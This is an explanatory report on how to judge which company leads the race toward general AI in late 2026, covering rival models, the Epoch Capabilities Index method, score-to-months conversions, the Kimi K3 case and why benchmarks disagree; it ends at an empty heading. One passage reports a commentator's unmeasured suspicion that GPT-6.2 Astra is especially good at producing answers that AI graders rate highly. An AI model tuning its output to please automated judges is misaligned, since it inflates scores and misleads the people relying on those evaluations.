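# How to assess progress and leadership in the race to build general AI systems

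## Who is racing, towards what, and what it means to be ahead

A small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, are racing to build software that can do most of the intellectual tasks people do. Such software is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The companies all start from large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next and are then trained further to work as assistants, programmers and research aides. There is no agreed test for whether a system is general, and the companies disclose only part of their work, so more than one answer to the question of who is ahead can be correct at the same time.

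### The competitors in December 2026

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, launched its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. It released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, in November. According to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*, paying ChatGPT subscribers and outside developers got both GPT-6.2 models on the same day, with Astra recommended for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday coding and writing.

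Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced its newest two on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). They are one model under two names. Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Anthropic still recommends Claude Opus 5.5, which dates from September, for most everyday work, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026).

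Google returned to the top tier in the autumn after what *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) called a long gap. Three large models followed. Google opened Gemini 4 Argon to the public on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*), announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*), and followed with Gemini 4 Neon on 19 November. Google claims that Neon matches or beats Carbon at three times the speed and 60% lower cost (Mint, *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon with Carbon-level performance at 3x speed*).

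Meta and xAI are a step behind these three by most accounts. Meta released its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, on 12 October, and its *Muse Wonder* (2026) presents them as leaders on personal and professional tasks that a model carries out by itself. SpaceX bought xAI, Elon Musk's company, in February and has merged it into an AI unit that also includes the social network X (bdnews24, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, 2026). xAI's last full release before mid-November was Grok 4.7, covered in September in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026).

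The main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, whose models by late summer 2026 included V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-Max, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, respectively. Alina Polyakova, who writes for the Center for European Policy Analysis, placed Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max near the top of the public rankings for coding and multi-step tasks. Both are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download their parameters (the numbers set during training) and run the models on their own machines. The leading American companies keep their parameters private, and their prices also differ. Polyakova put V4 Flash close to Anthropic's best coding model, at about 28 cents for output that costs $25 elsewhere.

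### How a company makes a system

The work starts with computing power and moves through a base model, post-training, a harness and internal use to public release. Outsiders can see the first and last stages fairly well, but for most of the stages in between they depend on what companies choose to disclose.

Computing power comes from tens of thousands of specialised chips, housed in data centres that draw as much electricity as a city. Construction and rental contracts on this scale are hard to hide. Teslarati's *Google wants more of SpaceX, reveals Elon Musk* reports that Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month for roughly 110,000 Nvidia chips, and that Anthropic's larger contract should reach about $3.1 billion a month in December. But companies keep private how many chips train the next model and how many answer existing customers' questions.

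The company then uses much of that computing power for pre-training. The model predicts each next piece of a vast body of text, and its parameters are adjusted after every batch to reduce its errors. This produces a base model, which predicts text well but has not been trained for particular skills. Engineers judge it by its log-perplexity (also called cross-entropy loss), which is its average prediction error on text it has not seen, so lower is better. Companies seldom publish this figure for their best models, so outsiders rarely learn how good a base model is, or even that it exists.

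Post-training draws skills such as reasoning and tool use out of the base model. Engineers first show the model examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), then let it attempt tasks and reward the successes (reinforcement learning). They can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation). This lets a company pass skills from its large model to a small one, and a follower learn from a leader's product.

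Musk's public comments give a rare view of these middle stages. In mid-September he expected Grok 4.8, a model of 2.5 trillion parameters, to finish training within the week, as the Chinese portal 凤凰网 reported in *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026). Eight weeks later the model was still not out. In a post that appears in The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite*, he wrote that pre-training was complete, but that the fine-tuning examples had needed a lot of cleaning, the team had rewritten its reinforcement-learning software from scratch, and test results were only "starting to climb". He gave no scores. A model that is reported to have "finished training" can therefore still need a good deal of work.

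A finished model still needs a harness, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and control of its working steps. In *The State of AI Report 2026*, the investor Nathan Benaich (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers changed the tools, context and feedback available to GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, but not its parameters. Its success rate on 100 software-repair tasks rose from 52.5% to 65.5%. The experiment covered only one model and one kind of task, but a 13-point gain is reason to be wary of any comparison between models that ran in different harnesses.

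Companies generally use a new model internally before releasing it. The time between a model's first internal use and its public release is called the deployment lag. Anthropic reports that, before their release, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Outsiders usually learn about this period afterwards, from the company itself.

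Public release is when independent testers can first measure a model, but it often happens in stages. Google gave Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners 13 days before releasing it to the public. Musk planned to let a limited set of users try Grok 4.8 and "see how it goes". Anthropic's public model, Fable, has the same underlying model as Mythos, which is available to vetted organisations, but with some abilities restricted. Tests of Fable may therefore understate what Mythos can do in cybersecurity.

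### Where the finish line is

One possible end point for the race is AGI, which OpenAI defines on its research page as "a system that can solve human-level problems". If the difficulty of the problems is what counts, the best models of late 2026 already have a strong claim to meeting that definition. Anthropic says its newest model solved two open problems in black hole physics, and Noam Brown of OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra surpasses the best humans in some domains.

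Now take the definition from the opening paragraph, a system able to do most intellectual tasks that people do. Breadth counts here, and a brilliant model with large gaps fails. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems and yet struggles to work out what the user wanted. That is one experienced user's judgement together with the reactions he collected, and no controlled test. If it is right, though, Astra could win under OpenAI's definition and lose under this one to a less gifted rival with fewer weak spots. (Some researchers make breadth precise by listing the components a general system needs, meaning parts or abilities such as reasoning, memory and tool use.)

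One could also define a general system as one that employers trust with most of the desk work they now pay people to do. No company has built such a system, but the company to watch would be the one businesses pay the most. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) puts Anthropic's share of business spending on direct access to language models at 55%, nearly double OpenAI's. However, sales are a poor measure of ability, and such counts miss some of Google's sales because it bundles its models with other products.

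The companies disagree about where AGI begins. On 3 September OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra marked the beginning of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). Eleven days later, when a user on X asked how close Grok 4.8 would come to AGI, Musk replied that AGI would be Grok 5. He also guessed, 凤凰网 reported, that the version just before Grok 5 might equal Astra. So Astra passes OpenAI's threshold but falls short of Musk's, and each company has set the threshold at one of its own products.

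In *High Stakes for Nations in the Great AI Race*, the computer scientist and AI educator Andrew Ng (2025) argued that AI is many technologies, that different countries lead in different ones, and that progress is continuous. He disagreed with nontechnical commentators who talk as if AGI were a discrete invention. In his view, the race has no single finish line, and a declaration of AGI would be mostly marketing. He also argued that a slight advantage in AI brings a proportionate advantage in economic growth and national power, unlike in the Olympic 100 metres, where a slight advantage in speed decides who gets the gold medal.

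The events of September 2026 fit the first part of Ng's argument well. His claim about proportion is more doubtful, because it assumes that a lead does not help produce a larger one. AI systems now do some of the work of building their successors. Benaich cites an internal count by Anthropic in which Claude led 26% of the company's measured model research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Researchers still set and supervised the tasks, and Benaich notes that nobody has yet demonstrated sustained improvement without people. But if AI's share of the work keeps rising, a small lead could grow into a large one even without a finish line. Ng himself argues in the same letter that momentum, compounded over a few years, becomes an unstoppable force. The important disagreement is about whether leads compound, and Ng's argument about finish lines does not settle it.

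A company that expects the first developer of general AI to gain nearly all the benefits has a reason to race, meaning to develop at full speed. Pacing means developing only as fast as safety work can keep up. The danger of going too fast is usually expressed as a hazard, the rate at which a disaster occurs per unit of time, given that none has occurred yet. Even a low hazard adds up over time. If the hazard were 1% a month, the chance of getting through a year without disaster would be 0.99^12, or about 89%.

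### Four meanings of "ahead"

In October 2026 Benaich called the frontier a race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In December Pejic called it a two-company race, leaving out OpenAI, although OpenAI had since released a model that roughly tied with Anthropic's best on one well-known index. Benaich was comparing models, whereas Pejic was comparing the means to build more of them.

The most familiar meaning of "ahead" is having the best released model. The frontier is the highest capability any developer has reached by a given date. The public frontier counts only released models, so outsiders can check who leads it. One common measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates for each model from its results on many tests.

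A company may instead have the best internal model. It can hold that model back to test its safety, because it lacks the chips to serve customers, or because the model is more useful internally. That company is at the true frontier, but public rankings will not show this until it releases the model.

Being ahead can also mean improving fastest. A company in fourth place that improves twice as fast as the others may be the one to worry about. Comparing rates requires a scale on which equal steps represent comparable amounts of progress. One candidate is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, such as 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

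Finally, a company can be in the best position to build the next model, with more chips, money, data or skilled staff than its rivals. Pejic's case rests on this. Anthropic raised $107 billion around its first public sale of shares, and Google designs its own chips and owns the data centres they run in. SpaceX shows that a company can be ahead in this sense and behind in others. Musk conceded in November that Grok 4.8 would not be as good as Claude Opus 5.5, yet Anthropic and Google both rent computing power from his company. It is unclear whether SpaceX can use that capacity to build a better Grok, since it can't train its own model on chips it has rented to a rival.

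A hypothetical example shows how the four differ. Suppose Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood are AI companies, one fair test covers everything they make, and an observer can see inside all four companies.

| Company | Score of released model | Score of best internal model | Points gained per month | Computing power for the next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 70 | 71 | 1 | 1 unit |
| Birch | 66 | 76 | 1 | 1 unit |
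| Cedar | 60 | 62 | 2.5 | 1 unit |
| Dogwood | 63 | 64 | 1 | 3 units |

Alder has the best released model, so a customer choosing software today should buy from it. Birch has the most capable system, including unreleased ones, which a government worried about present dangers would want to know. Cedar is last on both measures but is improving fastest. Dogwood has no lead that a test could detect, but it has three times as much computing power as anyone else for its next attempt.

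Even between two of these companies, the size of a lead depends on whether it is measured backward or forward in time. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had the capability the follower has now. Alder's released models score 70 and gain a point a month, so Alder was at Cedar's present score of 60 ten months ago. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present capability. Cedar gains 2.5 points a month, so it will reach 70 in four months. Cedar will still be behind then, because Alder will be at 74. If both keep their pace, they will draw level after a little under seven months.

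## How test scores are turned into a lead in months

A model that scores ten points higher than another on a test may be a month ahead or two years ahead, depending on how hard the test is and how fast models were improving at the time. The invented test that Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood took avoided this problem because each point stood for the same amount of progress. To get a similar result from real tests, analysts first put the scores on a common scale and then work out how quickly the leader moved along it.

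### One scale for many tests

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. (Google DeepMind funded the work and two of its researchers took part, so one of the companies in the ranking helped to design it.) Each test has two numbers. Its difficulty, D, is the capability a model needs to score 50%. Its slope, α, is how sharply scores rise around that point. Each model has just one number, its capability, C. The formula for the expected score is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%:

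expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 and the original GPT-4, which is 29 months older, has 1.60. WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, has a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0 by convention. GPT-5's expected score on it is therefore 1 / (1 + e^−2.65), or about 93%. The same calculation gives about 83% for GPT-4.

A harder test might have a difficulty of 2.65 and a slope of 4. GPT-5 should score 50% on it and GPT-4 about 1.5%. The same 29 months of progress that produce a 10-point difference on WinoGrande would produce a 48-point difference on this test. If the difficulty were 5, both models would score almost zero, and their scores would not show which was more capable.

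Real scores vary just as widely. In data from Epoch AI, GPT-5 mini scored 78% on a set of mock competition problems and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics test. Its ECI was about 142 regardless of the test, because each model has a single ECI.

Nobody can observe capability, difficulty or slope directly, so Ho and colleagues estimated them from 1,324 scores covering 179 models and 38 tests. A complete table would hold more than five times as many scores. Their software adjusts all the estimates together until the formula's predictions are as close as possible to the actual scores. Two models can be compared even if they were never given the same test. If A and B share one test, and B and C share another, B links A and C.

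The scores alone do not determine the zero point or the size of a unit. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would halving them all and doubling the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore had to fix WinoGrande's values by convention. For its public index, the ECI, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The two models are 0.84 apart on the original scale, so one original unit equals roughly 24 ECI points.

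An ECI score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 is as big an advance as one from 140 to 150. When the index was launched, a 5-point rise corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR. By that rule, a model 8 points ahead of another can handle tasks about three times as long.

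Giving each model a single number is a simplification, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge, because a model can be strong at code and weak at reading images. The number still predicts scores fairly well. For tests with more than 40 scores in the data, the average R² (the share of the variation that the predictions explain) was 0.81. Another weakness is that the result depends on how questions are grouped into tests. Splitting one test into two similar halves would nearly double its weight without adding any information about the models.

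### From points to months

Converting a gap in points into months also requires knowing how fast the frontier rises. Ho and colleagues found that it rose by 0.55 of their units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 ECI points a year (about 11 to 16). Even if a gap of 8 points were exactly right, it could therefore mean a lead of anywhere from six to nine months.

The best score also began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. A later analysis by Epoch AI separates reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, from earlier ones. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Eight points therefore equal 16 months of progress at the older rate and just under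 seven months at the newer one.

If both companies improve steadily, the backward-looking gap (how long ago the leader had the follower's current score) is the difference between their scores divided by the leader's rate of improvement. The forward-looking gap (how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current score) is the same difference divided by the follower's rate. The two gaps are equal only if both companies improve at the same rate.

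A new release can also change one gap without changing the other. Suppose that Alder, which scores 70, released a model tomorrow that scored 90. The backward-looking gap between Alder and Cedar would still be ten months, because the date on which Alder passed Cedar's score of 60 would not change. But the forward-looking gap would grow from four months to twelve, because Cedar would have 30 points to make up at 2.5 points a month. Someone who wants to know how long the leader will be the only one with a dangerous ability needs the forward-looking gap. Unfortunately, that gap is a forecast, while the backward-looking gap is based on past events.

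Even the backward-looking gap takes some judgement, because models arrive in steps. Suppose a leader released a model scoring 60 on 1 January and one scoring 70 on 1 May, and a follower reached 66 on 1 September. The leader never released a model that scored 66. There are three ways to deal with this:

- Count from the next model above, the one that scored 70. The gap is four months. This is probably too short, since the leader is likely to have passed 66 some time before May.
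- Count from the next model below, the one that scored 60. The gap is eight months, which is too long, because the January model was weaker than the follower's.
- Fit a line through the leader's models and read off the date at which it crosses 66. Here the line rises by 2.5 points a month and crosses 66 in mid-March, so the gap is about 5.6 months.

The analyst fits the line through many models, and often fits a second line for the follower. Comparing the two lines also shows whether the gap is growing or shrinking. But a line smooths over sudden changes, so a follower's real leap will look like a lucky outlier until the follower has released a few more models.

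### The case of Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Of the 35 tests Moonshot chose to publish, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. People began to ask whether China had caught up with the US. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) tried to measure the gap in months.

Epoch had not yet scored Kimi K3, so scaling01, a pseudonymous commentator, calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.53 (90% confidence interval 153.87 to 158.21) from the few results that Epoch and Moonshot had published. That put the model between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex (5 February) and GPT-5.4 Pro (5 March).

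scaling01 repeated the exercise on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives a lot of weight to everyday coding and office tasks. According to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), the model scored 57 there, comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

| Way of counting the backward-looking gap | Preliminary ECI | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|
| From the next model above | 4.4 months | 1.2 months |
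| From the next model below | 5.3 months | 1.6 months |
| Between trend lines | 6.1 months | 2.9 months |

The choice of index matters more here than the counting method. In every row, the ECI gap is at least twice as long as the gap on the other index, for the same model on the same day.

For the forward-looking gap, scaling01 took Claude Mythos Preview as the leader. Anthropic had launched this model to a limited group on 7 April. It had no official ECI, so scaling01 converted Anthropic's own version of the score and got 161 (90% interval 158 to 166). The trend line for Chinese models reaches 161 on 7 March 2027, 11 months after the launch of Mythos Preview (90% interval 8.7 to 14.4). Moonshot's own trend line reaches that score after 8.6 months (7.1 to 10.6), and Z.ai's after 8.8 (6.6 to 12.5).

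These figures count from April, when Mythos Preview appeared. By mid-July three months had passed, so China would need about 7.7 more months on the Chinese line and just over five on Moonshot's. The forecasts also assume that every trend continues. On the ECI lines, Chinese models never catch up, while on the Artificial Analysis lines they overtake American ones in late 2027.

All of this is one commentator's estimate. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi also placed the model on the existing Chinese trend, but this is weak confirmation because he too relied on a preliminary, unofficial ECI.

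Epoch AI has since given Kimi K3 an ECI of 157.33, with a 90% interval of 154.74 to 159.70, in its data of 1 September 2026. That is 1.8 points higher than the preliminary figure, but Kimi K3 still falls between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, so the range is still 4.4 to 5.3 months. Epoch's own trend line for the frontier, which runs entirely through American models, crosses 157.33 around 10 February, which gives a gap of 5.1 months.

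Part of Kimi K3's rise from 155.53 to 157.33 probably occurred because Epoch re-estimates every score whenever new results come in. Claude Fable 5's score also rose, from the 160 that scaling01 quoted in July to 162.48 in September. Comparing one model's July score with another's September score is therefore a mistake.

Kimi K3's score is uncertain, so its lag in months is too. The model would be 7.3 months behind Epoch's trend line if its score were at the bottom of its interval, and 3.1 months behind if it were at the top. "About five months" is a fair summary of the backward-looking gap on the ECI, but the gap could easily be two months shorter or longer.

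### When two models cannot be ranked

The same Epoch AI data show how often a ranking is too close to call. These six models all came out between April and July 2026:

| Model | ECI | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.48 | 159.33–165.76 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.71 | 158.95–164.88 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.59 | 158.91–164.69 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.06 | 158.72–164.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.73 | 155.63–159.77 |
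| Kimi K3 | 157.33 | 154.74–159.70 |

Only 1.4 points separate the top four, while each of their intervals is about 6 points wide. If the errors in the scores were independent, the chance that Fable 5 is really more capable than GPT-5.5 Pro would be about 61%. A headline that Anthropic led OpenAI that summer would therefore have had only slightly better than even odds of being right. Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8 cannot be ranked either.

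Two models' intervals can overlap slightly even when there is good evidence that one model is ahead. Those of Fable 5 and Kimi K3 overlap between 159.33 and 159.70. The two models would have the same true score only if Fable 5 were near the bottom of its range and Kimi K3 near the top of its own, which is unlikely. Fable 5 scores 5.2 points higher, with a margin of error of 4.1 points if the errors are independent, as assumed above, so it is very probably ahead.

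Epoch compares two models using a paired bootstrap, which is better than comparing their intervals by eye. It draws a random sample from its full set of test results, with some results appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculates every model's ECI from that sample. It repeats this many times and counts how often one model scores higher than the other. Each comparison uses two scores from the same sample. This pairing matters because a change in a test's estimated difficulty tends to move both models' scores in the same direction, and these shared errors are not evidence of which model is better.

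### Epoch's estimates of the main gaps

Beyond the single case of Kimi K3, Epoch AI has measured the gap between the United States and China for every day from 2023 to December 2025. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model available and calculates how long it had been since the best American model was no better, treating scores within 1 point as equal. The gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched GPT-4. Every model at the frontier throughout the period was American.

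The average gap over all days is longer than the gap on the day the follower launches a better model, because the gap then grows by a day every day until the follower improves again. Applying the same rule to Epoch's scores of September 2026 shows how large this effect is. On 15 July the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, and the gap was 7.1 months. Kimi K3 cut it to 4.4 months overnight, close to the smallest gap Epoch had recorded but still within the earlier range. By 1 September no Chinese model in the data had scored higher than Kimi K3, and the gap had grown back to 5.9 months.

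Epoch AI has made two estimates of the gap between open-weight and closed models. The earlier one covers January 2023 to October 2025. Its headline figure is three months, and the measured average is 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3). The average difference in scores is 7 points (interval 0 to 14). At times there was no gap, as in the summer of 2024, when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was statistically level with the best closed model. American models like this one help explain why the open-weight gap is shorter than the Chinese one, even though nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight.

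The later estimate, by Epoch AI, covers 1 January to 28 May 2026 and gives an average lag for open models of four months and 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points. Four months is well inside the earlier estimate's interval, and Epoch had since changed how it calculates the average, so the new figure doesn't establish that open models fell further behind.

The 8-point gap and the four-month gap seem inconsistent. At 15 points a year, 8 points should take 6.4 months, and at 14 points a year they should take 6.9. The mismatch arises mainly because Epoch counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed model if it beats that model in at least 5% of the bootstrap samples. The open-weight model may well be the weaker of the two, as long as the difference is not statistically significant. This rule makes the catch-up date earlier and so shortens the gap in months, but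 it doesn't change the gap in points.

On 28 May 2026, the last day of the period, the best open-weight model with a score was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, at 151.6. The first closed model to score higher was Gemini 3 Pro, at 153.5, which came out on 18 November 2025. By a strict comparison of scores, the gap was 6.3 months. But if Gemini 3 Pro and the next model to take the lead, GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2), were both too close to Kimi K2.6 to count as significantly better, the gap would be measured from 5 February 2026, when GPT-5.3 Codex took the lead with 155.9. It would then be 3.7 months.

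Epoch reports the same effect for the whole period. Requiring the open-weight model to have the higher score would raise the average from four months to six, close to the 6.4 that simple division gives. Both answers are valid. Four months is the time since the best closed model's score was last too close to the open model's to tell which was better, so it favors the follower. Six months is a better measure of how old the open model's level of capability is.

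Even six months may understate the lead of closed models over open-weight ones. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public tests. The estimate also leaves out models with too few public results for an ECI score, and the leading closed-model companies do not always release their best models.

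## Why different measures name different leaders

The strongest public models of November 2026 were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Which of them came first depended on the measure:

| Measure | What it covers | First place | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | Many tests combined | A tie at about 174 | Late November |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Office work, coding, science, general knowledge | Claude Fable 5.2 (65), ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra (62) | November |
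| GDPx | Professional tasks | GPT-6.2 Astra | Late November |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Very hard academic questions | Claude Fable 5.2 (74.2%) | November |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | GPT-6.2 Astra (95.8%) | Late November |
| Text Arena | Which answer users prefer | Claude Fable 5 | 7 July |

These figures are not equally reliable. Artificial Analysis, which ran the test, gives the order on the second line in its *Comparison of Models*, but the score of 65 comes from the trade publication PYMNTS and the 62 from thezvi, who also relays the GDPx and ARC-AGI-2 results. The ECI tie comes from a commentator, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and thezvi agrees that Epoch rates the two models equal. Anthropic, the model's developer, reported the exam score in *Claude Fable 5.2*. The Arena ranking predates both models, so it shows only whose answers users preferred in the summer.

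The score of 174 is also hard to compare with Epoch's scores of 1 September, when the best model had 162.48. The rise of 11.5 points in under three months would take ten months at the recent rate of 14 points a year. Some of the rise is surely real, since both companies released stronger models in between. But Epoch AI re-estimates old scores as new results come in, and may revise the two models that anchor the scale, so it is unclear how much of the rise comes from re-estimation. The tie is more reliable than the score itself, because a re-estimate tends to move both models in the same direction.

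### Which tests count, and for how much

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, combines nine tests into its index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge a quarter of the weight each, and individual tests between 5% and 15%. People chose those weights, whereas the ECI's weights come from the data, so the tests that provide the most information about a model count the most.

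The choice of weights matters because models perform unevenly across categories. *AA Intelligence Index* (Raschka, 2026) lists Mistral Large 4's scores as 40.6 in knowledge work, 31.7 in general knowledge, 18.9 in coding and 13.0 in science. Its total is 26. If knowledge work counted for half and the other three categories shared the rest equally, the total would be 30.9. If science counted for half instead, the same answers would total 21.7, about nine points less.

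A single test, AA-Briefcase, could account for Fable 5.2's entire three-point lead on the index. It gives models long business projects and rates their work with an Elo score, the kind of rating used for chess players. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from that score, divides by 2,000 and gives the result a 15% weight in the index, so a 400-point Elo advantage on this test adds three points.

How a test treats wrong answers can also change a ranking. AA-Omniscience asks factual questions and lets the model decline to answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% correctly, against 65.4% for its predecessor, Fable 5. But on the questions it didn't get right, Fable 5.1 gave a wrong answer instead of declining 72.6% of the time, against 63.6% for Fable 5. The newer model is ahead on accuracy alone, but the two are level on the test's combined score. November's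 index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and restraint from wrong answers a weight of 5%, which would put the newer model about 0.3 points behind on these two measures together.

Artificial Analysis also changes its tests often. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Claude Fable 5 at 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 59. In September, after Artificial Analysis revised the index, the same models scored 50 and 47. Neither model had changed, but the gap between them grew from one point to three.

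When GPT-6 Astra debuted that month, OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reported that its performance on the index was similar to GPT-5.6 Sol's. By 9 September, Astra was six points ahead of Sol and tied for first place on the revised index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Its score has since risen from 53 to 57, again because the index changed. Raschka keeps scores from different versions in separate fields for this reason, and anyone who quotes the index should give the version with the score.

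### What people prefer and what is correct

On a preference leaderboard such as Arena, users see answers from two unnamed models and pick the one they like better. The site turns these choices into ratings. On the usual Elo scale, a model that is d points ahead should win this share of comparisons:

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Stanford researchers put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 39 points in March 2026. Under the Elo formula, users would choose the American model's answer over the Chinese model's 55.6% of the time.

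It's hard to tell from a 55.6% win rate how much more capable the leading model is. Suppose users always choose a correct answer over a wrong one and pick at random when both answers are equally good. A model would then win 55.6% of comparisons if it alone was right on about 11% of questions and the two models were equally good on the rest. For someone with hard problems, that could be a big difference, even though the lead sounds very small. But the same win rate, and so the same Elo gap, could also come entirely from a friendlier tone or a neater layout, with no difference in correctness.

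OpenAI's standing in the summer of 2026 depended on the measure. In Arena's text ranking of 7 July, reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*, OpenAI was tenth, behind Google in seventh. Yet on the ECI, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was less than a point behind Fable 5, too small a gap to tell which model was ahead. Preferences also varied with the type of work. In Arena's separate ranking for multi-step tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 8.66% above the average model, which was about half of Fable 5's margin but ahead of Z.ai's GLM 5.2.

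Something similar happened with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Every, a company with a team of 30, tries out new models on its own work, and a smaller group there had access before release. According to thezvi, nobody who tried the model switched back to it. They found its writing worse than before and said it stopped too early on long coding jobs. Some other users, many of whom had hard mathematics or science problems, praised its progress on those problems, and one called it the smartest model he had worked with. These are anecdotes, but they are consistent with a model whose strengths show mainly on problems that most people never give it.

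The ECI contains no preference ratings, because Epoch needs scores that run from 0 to 1. Artificial Analysis does compare pairs of answers, but it uses AI models to choose between them. The judges are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, a mix meant to limit any bias towards a judge's own model family. That doesn't help if all the judges share a weakness. thezvi suspects, but has not measured, that Astra is especially good at producing answers that AI graders rate highly. If so, Astra ranks too high on any test with AI judges.

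### Effort, price and refusals

Most leading models now have an effort setting, which controls how long they work on a problem before answering. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives the results for one model at all five settings:

| Effort | Index score | Minutes per task | Output for the whole index (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 57 | 19.2 | 54.3 |
| Xhigh | 55 | 9.4 | 32.3 |
| High | 55 | 8.0 | 25.6 |
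| Medium (default) | 52 | 6.6 | 18.2 |
| Low | 43 | 3.1 | 10.3 |

The model's scores at the low and max settings are 14 points apart, far more than the gap between the leading companies. Someone who leaves the model on its default setting gets a 52, while the headline score is 57. Gaining the last two points takes more than twice as much time as the high setting.

Fable 5.2's lead in November depended on the effort setting. It scored 65 at max effort, but thezvi found that the leaders were all tied at 62 at xhigh, one step down. In early December Artificial Analysis listed Fable 5.2 ahead at both settings, but it had updated the index again by then, and a difference too small to show in rounded scores could also break a tie. Scores also depend on the harness, the software around the model. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with one harness and 100% with another on ARC-AGI-3, a newer set of puzzles.

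Ranking by price gives yet another order. When GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 tied in September, Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable $7.63, according to Artificial Analysis. A company with a fixed budget could have bought more than twice as much work of the same measured quality from OpenAI. For most customers, that makes Astra the clear winner. The price difference doesn't break the tie over which company can build the more capable system, although lower cost matters if a company wants to run thousands of copies on its own research.

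Testers also have to decide how to score refusals. Anthropic's safeguards stop Fable 5 from answering some questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by DeepLearning.AI, explains that testers could count a blocked question as a failure, or pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and count that answer. Artificial Analysis did the latter for roughly 8% of the tasks in its index.

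That decision may have determined which model came first. In July, Fable 5 had 60 points, GPT-5.6 Sol 59, Kimi K3 57 and Opus 4.8 56. If Opus 4.8 did about as well on the blocked tasks as on the others, it contributed about 4.5 of Fable 5's 60 points (8% of 56). Counting those tasks as failures would have put Fable 5 at about 55.5, behind both Sol and Kimi K3. This estimate is rough because the blocked tasks are not typical. Neither method measures what Anthropic's underlying model can do, since the blocked tasks are either counted as failures or scored on a weaker model's answers.

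### Tests that stop working

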